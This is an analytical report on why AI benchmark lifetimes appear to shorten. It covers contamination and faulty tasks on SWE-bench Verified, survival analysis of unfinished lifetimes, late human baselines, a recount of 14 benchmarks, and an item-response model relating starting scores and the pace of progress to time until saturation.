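Targeted training is a weak explanation for the largest drop in benchmark lifetimes because it is much older than the market for training environments. Most systems tested on MNIST or GLUE had been trained on exactly those tasks. Developers now add targeted training to models that already have broad knowledge, and can do so for many kinds of task at once. This change may have shortened the lifetimes of recent programming and agent benchmarks, but it came too late to affect SQuAD or GLUE.

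### Contamination and SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination and faulty tasks can distort scores late in a benchmark's life. In the six months to February 2026, the best score on its 500 software problems rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

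The company selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the grading tests required details that the problem description did not mention. One test needed a function with the exact name "get_annotation", so a correct solution with another name failed.
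- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a fix for three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

These percentages apply to problems that were hard for o3, so they overstate how common faults were in the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up at least 16% of the 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%. The record of 80.9% was therefore probably close to the highest achievable score, with faulty problems accounting for much of the gap to 100%.

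Some models did solve problems that should have been nearly impossible without inside knowledge, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software in question, had added the setting around version 4.1. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record had risen in six months. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them the model solved from memory.

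OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out anything they remembered. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models revealed knowledge of at least some problems:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced the original programmer's fix from a short piece of the description.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word.
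- Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the problem and the fix when it had only the problem's identification number.

This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how many points contamination added, because OpenAI published examples rather than the share of problems each model had memorized. The fixes are also part of popular open-source programs, so a model could learn them without seeing the benchmark, just as a human expert on Django might know about "edit_only".

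OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. OpenAI's checks found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Yet OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This is evidence that contamination is not the main reason for fast progress on programming tests, though targeted training could still be a cause.

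The replacement also had faults. An automatic review flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. On closer inspection, a team using AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were unsound and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too lenient, but roughly a quarter of the tasks had faults that could make a correct solution fail. The best model passed more than 80% of the tasks, so it must have passed some of those faulty ones, perhaps through luck, good guesses about the code's conventions or knowledge of the original fix.

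### Popularity and saturation

If effort shortens lifetimes, the benchmarks that attract most of it should saturate first. Akhtar and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 60 language benchmarks. Those with more citations did tend to be more saturated, but they were also older. After the researchers adjusted for age, none of their three measures of popularity had a statistically significant relationship with saturation:

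| Measure of popularity | Correlation with saturation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Growth in citations | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Appearances in developers' reports | 0.05 | 0.73 |

A p-value of 0.12 means that a correlation at least this strong would appear about one time in eight if there were no relationship. With so few benchmarks, the true correlation for citations could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.45, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

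Popularity is also a poor measure of effort. Researchers can cite a benchmark without trying to improve scores on it, and companies can train for one without publishing anything. A test can also appear in fewer reports because it is saturated, so one that saturates quickly may collect fewer appearances than one that lasts. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) found no scores on MMLU or MATH-500 for the four frontier models they surveyed in August 2026.

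The researchers mainly chose tests in regular use, so most of the 60 benchmarks were already popular. Targeted training on programming tasks can also raise scores on a little-known programming test as much as on a famous one, so total effort could matter a great deal without making popular tests saturate sooner.

Adjusting for age is also difficult, because effort accumulates as a benchmark gets older. Akhtar and colleagues interpret the effect of age as a sign of "cumulative exposure", meaning that developers repeatedly optimise for the same fixed test. But developers have also run more generations of better models on older tests, so age can't separate effort from general progress. The researchers acknowledge that they can't identify the cause from their data.

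### Telling skill from a higher score

More attempts produce real skill when a team finds a better method. Targeted training can do so too, although the skill may be narrow. A model that has practised on a copy of Excel may really be better at using spreadsheets. Contamination and lucky runs raise the score without a matching gain in skill. Researchers can tell these sources apart by changing one part of the test at a time and checking whether a model keeps its lead:

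| Source of a model's lead | New questions of the same kind | Same questions in another format | Equal practice for every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better general ability | Lead remains | Lead remains | Lead remains |
| Narrow skill from practice | Lead remains | Lead mostly remains | Lead shrinks |
| Familiarity with the format | Lead remains | Lead shrinks | Lead shrinks |
| Memorised answers | Lead shrinks | Lead mostly remains | Lead mostly remains |
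| A lucky run | Lead disappears | Lead disappears | Lead disappears |

New questions expose memorisation only if they don't overlap with the model's training data. Before training a model to work at a computer's command line, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 practice tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for shared wording, close paraphrases and similar meaning. A developer that removes such overlaps can still train for a benchmark's type of task, so clean training data don't show that a score reflects general ability.

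In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) developed a way to give models equal practice without a separate training set. A model first practises on one question with a known answer. It then answers each benchmark question many times without seeing the answer key, and the training rewards answers that match its most common one.

The researchers applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that other teams had trained further in mathematical reasoning. In the published results, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original model. After equal practice, the gap almost disappeared. Part of the published gap may reflect differences in how each team ran the tests. But since the practice supplied almost no correct answers, the original model must already have had much of the ability it showed afterwards.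 When the researchers practised on half of one benchmark and tested on the other half, scores were nearly the same on both, so the models hadn't merely adapted to particular questions.

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models kept their lead after equal practice. Their developers had trained them on a stronger model's worked solutions, which suggests that some targeted training adds lasting reasoning ability.

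Unfamiliarity can also make a new benchmark look harder than it is. Wang and Heckel found that, after practice, a model that had initially scored low on a test of clinical diagnosis reached an accuracy comparable to doctors'. A low starting score may thus partly reflect how unusual the task is, and the first rapid gains may come from models getting used to it. Outside researchers can't easily check this for closed frontier models, because giving each model the same practice requires access to its parameters or the developer's permission to retrain it.

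## Do lifetimes shorten when all benchmarks are counted alike?

All four explanations assume that benchmark lifetimes have shortened, but part of the shortening may come from how people count them. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, writes that "benchmark turnover accelerated" and gives lifetimes of about two years for GLUE, four for MMLU and two for SWE-bench Verified. In order of release, these lifetimes double and then halve, so they don't show acceleration.

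### Unfinished lifetimes

Recent benchmarks can look short-lived simply because the durable ones are still in use. Suppose that equal numbers of each year's benchmarks last one, two, three, four and five years, and that this never changes. The true average is always three years. At the end of 2026, someone averages the lifetimes that are already complete:

| Released at the start of | Lifetimes completed by the end of 2026 | Average |
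|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years | 3 years |
| 2023 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 years | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | 1, 2 and 3 years | 2 years |
| 2025 | 1 and 2 years | 1.5 years |

The average falls by half although the benchmarks' actual lifetimes haven't changed. Using the current age of each unsaturated benchmark as its lifetime still makes newer benchmarks look shorter-lived. Those from 2025 would count as lasting 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2 years, an average of 1.8, while those from 2024 would average 2.4.

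Unfinished, or censored, lifetimes are common. Nearly half of the benchmarks that Deveci and Ataman studied had not reached their threshold. Erdil and Sevilla concluded from their records up to November 2021 that machine-learning benchmarks in general were still far from saturation.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. *SurvSet* (2022), a collection of practice datasets, explains that this is why the methods for handling it are called survival analysis. The most common, the Kaplan-Meier method, uses each unfinished case for as long as it has been observed. The analyst takes the benchmarks still unsaturated at each age, calculates the share that stay unsaturated through the next step, and multiplies the shares from successive steps together.

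Take five benchmarks from the start of 2024 and five from the start of 2025 in the example above:

- In their first year, two of the ten become saturated, so 80% survive.
- In their second year, two of the remaining eight do, so three quarters of the 80% survive, which is 60%.
- The three surviving tests from 2025 are only two years old, so they now leave the calculation. Three tests from 2024 remain, and one of them becomes saturated in its third year. Two thirds of the 60% survive, which is 40%.

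More than half of the benchmarks survive two years and fewer than half survive three, so the median lifetime is three years, the same as for the benchmarks from 2015. From the 2025 benchmarks alone, the analyst could correctly conclude only that the median is longer than two years.

The method is fair only if benchmarks drop out of the calculation for reasons unrelated to how soon they would have saturated. That holds for benchmarks that are simply too new, but often not for those that developers have lost interest in. Deveci and Ataman observed that once a company's models do well on a benchmark, the company tends to report it less often or drop it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* notes that developers may also leave out a test because of cost or strategy. So when scores stop appearing, an analyst can't safely assume that the benchmark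 has saturated or treat it as an ordinary unfinished case.

There appears to be no published survival analysis of benchmark lifetimes. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies but chose not to reconstruct how long benchmarks took to be replaced. Akhtar and colleagues used a snapshot of data and left continuous records of leaderboard scores to future work. Researchers have applied survival analysis to related subjects. For example, *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) used Kaplan-Meier estimates for the lifespans of software projects and included projects that were still active, counting their lifespans up to the day of data collection.

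The closest study, *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026), covers models rather than benchmarks. It tracked the use of 62 language models in scientific papers, defining a model's lifespan as how long its yearly use stays above half its peak. With each later year of release, lifespans were 23% shorter and models reached their peak 27% sooner.

Trišović left out models whose use was still rising, the practice that produces the false trend in the example. The data end in 2025, so they can't show a later peak for a model from 2023. As a check, Trišović repeated the analysis with only models above a certain age, and the trend weakened only slightly. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because in the example the averages still fall from 3 to 2 years when benchmarks less than three years old are left out. The false trend disappears only when every benchmark in the sample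 is at least five years old, the length of the longest lifetime.

### Forgotten benchmarks

Recent benchmarks look less durable than they are because some have not yet been saturated, so their full lifetimes are unknown. The older benchmarks that people remember also tend to be the ones that lasted, which makes older benchmarks in general look more durable than they were. Researchers still mention MNIST because they used it for decades, whereas a test from 1998 that systems solved within a year would have had little time to become famous.

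Suppose people remember a benchmark from 2015 only if it lasted at least three years. In the example, the remembered benchmarks lasted three, four or five years, an average of four. The completed lifetimes from 2025 average 1.5 years, so lifetimes appear to fall by 2.5 years even though they did not change. Forgetting the short-lived benchmarks accounts for one year of the apparent fall, and leaving out unfinished lifetimes accounts for the other 1.5 years.

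The best-known charts could have this problem. Contextual AI explicitly chose "well-known" language benchmarks for its 2023 update, and the 14 benchmarks whose dates appear earlier are also famous. Ott and colleagues found that use is concentrated on a few datasets, and more so when older ones are included. Among language datasets of all ages, the most-used 10% appeared in as many papers as all the rest, while among those from 2018 it took the top 22% to match the rest. In computer vision, the top 5% of datasets of all ages matched the rest. Forgotten datasets only partly explain why including older ones increases the concentration, because older datasets have also had longer to collect papers.

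Larger collections don't fill the gap. The number of benchmarks in Ott and colleagues' data begins to rise only in 2013, and those from before 2015 have few early results. The data are also unreliable for the most recent years. The researchers call a benchmark "disbanded" if it has no further results, and the number of disbanded benchmarks is highest in 2021. They think this is partly because their data stop in mid-2022. A benchmark that had only gone a year without results would look disbanded.

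Some forgotten tests were never saturated. A survival analysis would record the lifetime of DARPA's Broadcast News speech series, for example, as at least three years. Counting it as exactly three years would make early lifetimes look too short.

The famous charts also omit some durable old tests. Deveci and Ataman name ActivityNet, a 2015 test of recognising activities in videos. None of the models they studied had reached 80% on it by August 2025.

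### Human baselines that came late

For several benchmarks, nobody measured how well people did until machines had nearly caught up. The ImageNet contest began in 2010, but its human baseline appeared in September 2014, and a system passed it five months later. Microsoft published its human baseline for Switchboard 16 years after the test came out, in the same paper as the system that matched it. A system beat GLUE's human baseline less than two weeks after it appeared. GPQA, by contrast, was released with a human baseline.

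A late baseline doesn't lengthen a lifetime by itself, because one can look back and find the first system that met it. But the date depends heavily on which people the researchers happened to measure. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives three human error rates:

| Human error rate | Who and how many images | When systems passed it | Time since the first contest |
|---|---|---|---|
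| 12.0% | A second annotator, 258 images | Between the 2012 and 2014 contests | 2 to 4 years |
| 5.1% | The main annotator, 1,500 images | February 2015 | 5 years |
| 2.4% | An "optimistic" estimate, 204 images | 2017 contest | 7 years |

The usual human error rate of 5.1% comes from a well-prepared person. According to *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), the Microsoft paper that first reported a lower rate, the annotator had trained on other ImageNet pictures and saw 13 example images for each category while working. Microsoft's 4.94% was also too close to 5.1% to show that its system had beaten the annotator, since a sample of 1,500 images has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, credits a later system, ResNet, with first beating people. ResNet won the 2015 contest with an error rate of 3.57%, clearly below the human rate, but using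 its result instead moves the date by less than a year.

The late measurement of human error rates shortened Switchboard's recorded lifetime. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) still used the old estimate that people get about 4% of words wrong. The new measurements of 5.9% and 5.1% set an easier target. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) gives the best published result at the time as 4.3%, so by the old estimate Switchboard was still unsaturated after 22 years.

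Late baselines can therefore move a date by years in either direction, so they don't consistently exaggerate how much lifetimes have shortened. Even measured against the least accurate annotator, ImageNet lasted at least two years, longer than GLUE or SuperGLUE. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that baselines from small or convenient groups of people make "human level" mean something different on every test. If they are right, a count based on human baselines should be checked against one that doesn't use them.

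### A recount under two definitions

The recount below uses the same 14 benchmarks and extends to November 2026. Under the first definition, a benchmark is saturated once the best system matches or passes the human baseline. Under the second, it is saturated once the best score reaches 90%, which is close to the cut-off in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The second definition ignores differences between the tests' ceilings, but estimates of those ceilings are poor. The paper's growth curves, fitted to the best scores, gave a ceiling of 92% for GPQA Diamond, which models have since passed, and an impossible 104% for HumanEval.

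For MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet, a score of 90% means an error rate of 10%. "At most" means that an earlier system may already have reached the level.

| Benchmark | Release | Time to human baseline | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | 14 years | None (above 99% at release) |
| Switchboard | 2000 | 16–17 years | At most 15 years |
| ImageNet | 2010 (contest) | 5 years | At most 4 years |
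| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | 19 or 28 months | At most 28 months |
| GLUE | 2018 | 14 months | 15–33 months |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | 20 months | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 61 months | 73 months |
| MMLU | 2020 | 39 months | 39 or 51 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 10 or 13 months | 24 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | No baseline | At most 23 months |
| FrontierMath | 2024 | No baseline | At most 22 months |
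| HLE | 2025 | No baseline | Censored at 22 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 11 months | At most 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (standard setup) | 2026 | Censored at 8 months | Censored at 8 months |

Some of the 90% dates need explaining. IBM's speech system had an error rate of 8.0% on Switchboard in May 2015. On MMLU, Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% in December 2023 with the help of repeated answers, and Kaliaperumal lists 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 a year later.

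Kaliaperumal also gives July 2026 scores of 95% to 97% on SWE-bench Verified for three models, from independent tests. A model that failed all 82 problems OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty would score at most 84%. A model at 97% fails only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Memory of the original fixes may have helped, but scores on the test now have little room to rise.

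A benchmark that is not yet saturated can become so quickly, as FrontierMath did. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the best scores were 40.7% on the main part and 31.3% on the hardest level. About nine months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a corrected version of the hardest level. The table is based on the assumption that the easier levels are at least as close to saturation.

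Kaplan-Meier medians for the three periods are:

| Released | Median time to human baseline | Median time to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | 14 years (3 tests) | At most 4 years (3 tests) |
| 2016–2020 | 20–28 months (5 tests) | 20–33 months (5 tests) |
| Since 2023 | 10–11 months (3 tests, 1 censored) | At most 23 months (6 tests, 2 censored) |

Censoring matters little for this list because most of the recent tests had reached 90% by November 2026. Leaving out those that hadn't would change the recent medians by less than a month.

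### Where the shortening remains

Lifetimes measured against human baselines fell sharply between the tests from before 2016 and those from 2016 to 2020. The decline is much weaker with a 90% cut-off. Of the tests from before 2016, only Switchboard took much longer to reach 90% than later ones did. Models had passed 90% on MNIST before its release, and they took four years on ImageNet, which is no longer than they took on ARC-AGI-1 or, by one count, MMLU.

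But a fixed cut-off understates the lifetime of MNIST, which stayed informative far above 90%. The earlier estimates of when scores neared each test's practical ceiling avoid this problem. By those estimates, MNIST lasted 14 years, ImageNet seven and Switchboard up to 21, longer than any later benchmark in the table. The first fall in lifetimes is therefore probably real for these famous tests, though its size depends on how saturation is defined.

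The second fall in lifetimes, between the tests from 2016 to 2020 and those since 2023, appears only when lifetimes are measured to the human baseline. It comes largely from the lower baselines on the newer tests. People scored between 82% and 91% on the tests from 2016 to 2020, except that the baseline for ARC-AGI-1 is its prize target of 85%. Experts scored about 70% on GPQA Diamond, and the average participant scored about 60% on ARC-AGI-2. Models could therefore pass people with lower scores on the newer tests, and on GPQA Diamond they needed another 14 months after that to reach 90%.

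The measured lifetime of ARC-AGI-2 depends on the target score. Its best score in February 2026 was 84.6%, just below the 85% target for ARC-AGI-1. With that target, ARC-AGI-2 would have lasted between 11 and 20 months instead of 11. That is still much shorter than ARC-AGI-1's five years, so lifetimes within this family of tests shorten either way.

Under the 90% definition, the typical recent test lasted about as long as the typical test from 2016 to 2020. MMLU and ARC-AGI-1 lasted longest in the earlier period, and no recent test that has saturated lasted as long as they did. HLE has not yet saturated and could still last that long.

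*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which tests knowledge about Taiwan, shows that neither definition captures everything. Its questions were chosen in August 2026 so that the models then available would score between about 47% and 75%. Seven weeks later, 22 of 108 models scored above that range, and the best scored 91.6%. The paper argues that the test will still separate models for a long time because their scores span 91 points. But that span includes many weak models, and only eight models scored above 85%. The test may remain useful for ranking ordinary models long after it can no longer separate the best ones.

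### How much so few cases can show

The first drop in lifetimes is based on three early benchmarks and five later ones. If release date made no difference, the early benchmarks would rank this high or higher by lifetime in only 2 of 56 possible orderings, or about 4% of the time. For the second drop, the two recent benchmarks that have already saturated had shorter lifetimes than all five from 2016 to 2020, which would happen by chance in 1 of 21 orderings, or about 5% of the time.

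These figures would be fairly strong evidence if the benchmarks were a random sample and the periods had been chosen in advance, but neither is true. Adding four forgotten tests from before 2016 that lasted less than two years would pull the early median below two years and remove the first fall. Four such tests could plausibly have existed, and a sample of famous benchmarks can't rule that out.

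A single wrong entry can also change the result. Kaliaperumal lists T5 at 90.3 on SuperGLUE in October 2019, but T5's developers reported 88.9. Because the wrong score is above the human baseline, using it would cut SuperGLUE's lifetime from 20 months to five, and the recent tests would no longer have the shortest lifetimes.

Robot control offers an independent comparison, because *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* measures every test's lifetime by the same rule. The completed lifetimes are all under two years, but they rise and fall from older to newer tests instead of steadily shortening. The study forecasts that the newest test, RoboDojo, will last about 14 months, with a range of 9 to 18. RoboDojo may saturate sooner, since Anthropic has reported a score of 65% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 42% for the best system in the study's calculations.

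These lifetimes show no clear shortening, even though the study finds that the best robot programs have improved about ten times as fast since June 2026. New robot tests also became much harder over the same years. The tests were all released within three years, so they can't show whether lifetimes fell before that, but they show that benchmarks can be saturated within months of release without successive lifetimes getting shorter.

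## How much starting scores and the pace of progress each explain

Since 2023, many benchmarks have started with much lower scores than their predecessors, and models have improved faster. A lower starting score should make a benchmark take longer to saturate, while faster progress should shorten that time. The equation behind the ECI can be used to quantify both effects.

### The equation

Ho and colleagues calculate a model's expected score on a benchmark as

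score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. For ARC-AGI-1, Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score σ(0.21 × 4.6), or about 72%.

The equation comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different tests. It is normally applied to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because many developers publish only overall scores.

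The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. A program fits the equation to these scores by adjusting each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. That requires estimating 253 numbers, with only about five scores for each. In a test that repeatedly held back a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest, the equation accounted for 86% of the variation in the held-back scores, with a typical error of about ten percentage points.

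### From scores to lifetimes

Ho and colleagues don't calculate benchmark lifetimes, so the next step extends their work and is not one of their results. Turning the equation around gives

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)) = α(C − D)

The logit, or log-odds, of a score is 0 at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. If the capability of the best model grows by g points a year, the logit of the best score grows by αg a year. The time to get from a starting score s₀ to a final score s₁ is then

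T = [logit(s₁) − logit(s₀)] / (αg)

Difficulty no longer appears in the formula, so a harder benchmark lasts longer only because its starting score is lower. The ECI's arbitrary units don't affect the result either, since doubling every capability score would double g and halve α.

Suppose a benchmark counts as saturated at 90%, which is a logit of 2.20. If the starting score is 5% (a logit of −2.94), scores must rise by 5.14 logits to reach saturation. If it is 35% (a logit of −0.62), they must rise by 2.82. At the same rate of progress in logits, the benchmark with the lower starting score takes 1.8 times as long to saturate.

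For the pace, Epoch AI estimated 6 ECI points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, though both rates come from benchmark scores themselves. Going from 6 to 14 cuts every lifetime to 6/14, or 43%. With ARC-AGI-1's slope of 0.21, the four combinations are:

| Starting score | Lifetime at 6 points a year | Lifetime at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 months | 21 months |
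| 35% | 27 months | 11 months |

A benchmark that starts at 5% under the faster pace lasts 78% as long as one that starts at 35% under the slower pace. So lifetimes could have fallen by about a fifth even if benchmark makers had made their tests much harder for current models. To cancel the speed-up completely, they would have needed a starting score of about 1.2%.

These results depend partly on the S-shape. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted slightly better than the S-curve. On a straight line, scores that start at 5% have to rise 85 percentage points to reach 90%, and scores that start at 35% have to rise 55, so a benchmark with the lower start lasts only 1.5 times as long. The 78% figure then falls to 66%. The data can't show which shape is right, but the speed-up outweighs the lower start with either one.

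### The spread of difficulty

A benchmark has a gentler slope when its questions vary more in difficulty. Epoch AI's page compares ARC-AGI-1 with WeirdML, the test of machine-learning programming. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is lower, at 0.08. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI-1 and 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, that is 11 months for ARC-AGI-1 and two and a half years for WeirdML. This 2.6-fold difference in slope changes lifetimes more than either the speed-up or the lower start in the example above.

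The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* considers a test with 1,000 questions. If they are all about equally hard, the test measures small differences between models precisely, but only near that level of difficulty. Varying the difficulty widely makes the test useful for many more models, but less precise, because few questions suit any one model. Adding questions improves precision at every level but takes more money and labour.

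The same new model can raise scores on different benchmarks by very different amounts. GPT-5.2 came out four weeks after GPT-5.1 and has an ECI 3.7 points higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that the score rose from 17.6% to 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and from 76.3% to 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified. In log-odds, the first gain is almost eight times as large as the second. Different slopes could explain this, but SWE-bench Verified was also close to the limit set by its faulty problems, and GPT-5.2 may have improved more at puzzles than at programming.

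### Three benchmarks compared with the formula

ARC-AGI-1 fits the equation well for ordinary releases. The expected scores below use Epoch AI's difficulty and slope for the benchmark and its ECI for each model:

| Model | Release | ECI | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 3% | About 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 71% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 84% | 86.2% |
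| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 88% | 90.5% |

This is a weak test, because Epoch AI used ARC-AGI-1 scores to estimate the slope and difficulty. The timing is a little more informative. At 14 points a year, the formula gives 21 months to get from 5% to 90%, and models took 19. The frontier rose by about 17 points a year over that period, and at that pace the formula gives about 18 months.

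But general models had scored 5% or less for four and a half years before those 19 months. The formula isn't useful for that earlier period if the starting score is 0%, because the logit of 0% is minus infinity.

OpenAI's o3 is also a clear exception. By the equation, its preview scores of 75.7% and 87.5% in December 2024 correspond to ECIs of about 151 and 155, which frontier models reached 11 to 12 months later. The released version of o3 has an ECI of 147, which corresponds to an expected score of 59%. François Chollet, ARC-AGI's creator, says that the preview system had trained on the benchmark's public training puzzles and that the higher score took 172 times as much computing as the lower one (quoted by the blogger Willison, 2024). Targeted training and spending may therefore have helped a system pass the 85% prize target about a year earlier, but they made much less difference to when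 a system reached 90%. Willison also quotes the ARC Prize Foundation's estimate that GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% at about $12 a puzzle, compared with $4,500 for the o3 preview.

The outcome of the equation's forecast for WeirdML is not yet known. When the benchmark came out in January 2025, the best model on the ECI was o1, with an expected score of 45%. An expected score of 90% requires an ECI of about 173. Epoch AI's trend line reaches that level in March 2027, which would give WeirdML a lifetime of 26 months. The highest ECI on Epoch AI's *Models* page is 166, for an OpenAI model released in September 2026, which corresponds to an expected score of 84%.

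The formula predicted scores badly on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a model needs an ECI of 161.6 to score 50% and about 176 to score 95%, which implies a slope of about 0.2. At that slope, a model with an ECI of 166 should score about 71%, and a model should need an ECI of about 181 to score 98%. The trend line would reach 181 only in late 2027, but GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected version in 2026, about a year earlier.

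Ho and colleagues had warned of this kind of error. When a benchmark is new, most models score near zero, where the S-curve is almost flat, so it is hard to tell from the scores how far away the steep part is. They think their method therefore probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. The correction of Tier 4's answer key may also have raised scores. The blog post advises taking its curves "with a huge grain of salt".

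### Guessing, faulty keys and scores near zero

The basic equation runs from 0% to 100%, but few benchmarks do. Guessing scores 25% on a test with four options, so GPQA Diamond's starting score of 39% was only 14 points above chance. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page, the current index rescales such scores so that guessing counts as zero:

adjusted score = (score − 25%) / 75%

Correcting for guessing lowers GPQA Diamond's starting score of 39% to 19% and a score of 90% to 87%. The gap between the two scores grows from 2.6 to 3.3 in log-odds, so ignoring guessing makes the expected lifetime about a fifth too short.

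Faulty answer keys have the opposite effect. Epoch AI puts the error rate at 43% for the main part of FrontierMath's first version, so a perfect solver would have scored about 57%. GPT-5.2's 40.3% in December 2025 was therefore about 71% of the achievable score. The remaining distance to 90% was 2.6 on the raw score but 1.3 on the adjusted score, which halves the benchmark's remaining lifetime.

Very low starting scores are also hard to use because a small test can't reliably distinguish between scores that imply quite different lifetimes. The distance to 90%, in log-odds, is 6.8 from a start at 1% but 9.1 from a start at 0.1%, so a benchmark that starts at 0.1% should last a third longer. On a test with 100 questions, both would usually produce a score of 0% or 1%. Across Press's recommended range of 0.1% to 10%, expected lifetimes differ by a factor of two. A low score may also exaggerate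 the distance if it comes partly from filtering out the questions current models can answer.

### One number for every skill

The formula uses the same pace g for every benchmark, although models improve faster at some skills than at others. Models with the same overall capability can also score very differently on the same test. In Epoch AI's data, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a version of GPT-5 nano both have an ECI of 139.2, but they scored 58% and 74% on OTIS Mock AIME. Based on a slope estimated from other scores on that test, the gap equals about three ECI points, or two to three months of progress at the recent pace.

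*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single capability measure with four, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. The four measures predicted held-back scores much better than the single one. The model is limited because the lab had only 6% of the possible scores and had to add assumptions before most runs agreed. If the four skills are real, a benchmark's lifetime depends on how fast models improve at the skills it tests, and a single rate of progress will be too fast for some benchmarks and too slow for others.

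Targeted training could distort the single number too. Ho and colleagues checked for this by estimating capability separately from nine recent benchmarks that large developers report and ten that they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The frontier rises by 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, so the difference equals less than three months of progress. The test can't detect training that raises scores on both groups, but it gives little support to the idea that the pace comes mostly from work on a few famous tests.

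### Starting scores and pace in the record

The same formula can be run backwards on benchmarks without a published slope. Dividing the distance to 90% by the time taken gives αg, the yearly gain in log-odds. These figures use the raw starting scores and the recounted lifetimes:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Distance to 90% | Time to 90% | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 51% | 2.2 | At most 28 months | At least 0.9 |
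| GLUE | 70% | 1.4 | 15–33 months | 0.5–1.1 |
| SuperGLUE | 71.5% | 1.3 | 20 months | 0.8 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% | 3.6 | 73 months | 0.6 |
| MMLU | 43.9% | 2.4 | 39 or 51 months | 0.6 or 0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% | 2.6 | 24 months | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | 2.9 | At most 23 months | At least 1.5 |
| FrontierMath | Under 2% | Over 6.1 | At most 22 months | At least 3.3 |
| HLE | 8% | 4.6 | Not reached in 22 months | 1.9 so far |
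| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | 5.7 | At most 20 months | At least 3.4 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (standard setup) | Under 1% | Over 6.8 | Not reached in 8 months | At least 8.9 so far |

The median distance rose from 2.2 for tests released between 2016 and 2020 to 5.2 for those released since 2023. Lower starting scores alone would have more than doubled the typical lifetime. But the median gain per year rose by a factor of three to four, which was enough to offset the longer distance and probably to shorten lifetimes slightly. Lifetimes to 90% could therefore hold steady or fall a little even as benchmarks became much harder for the models of their time.

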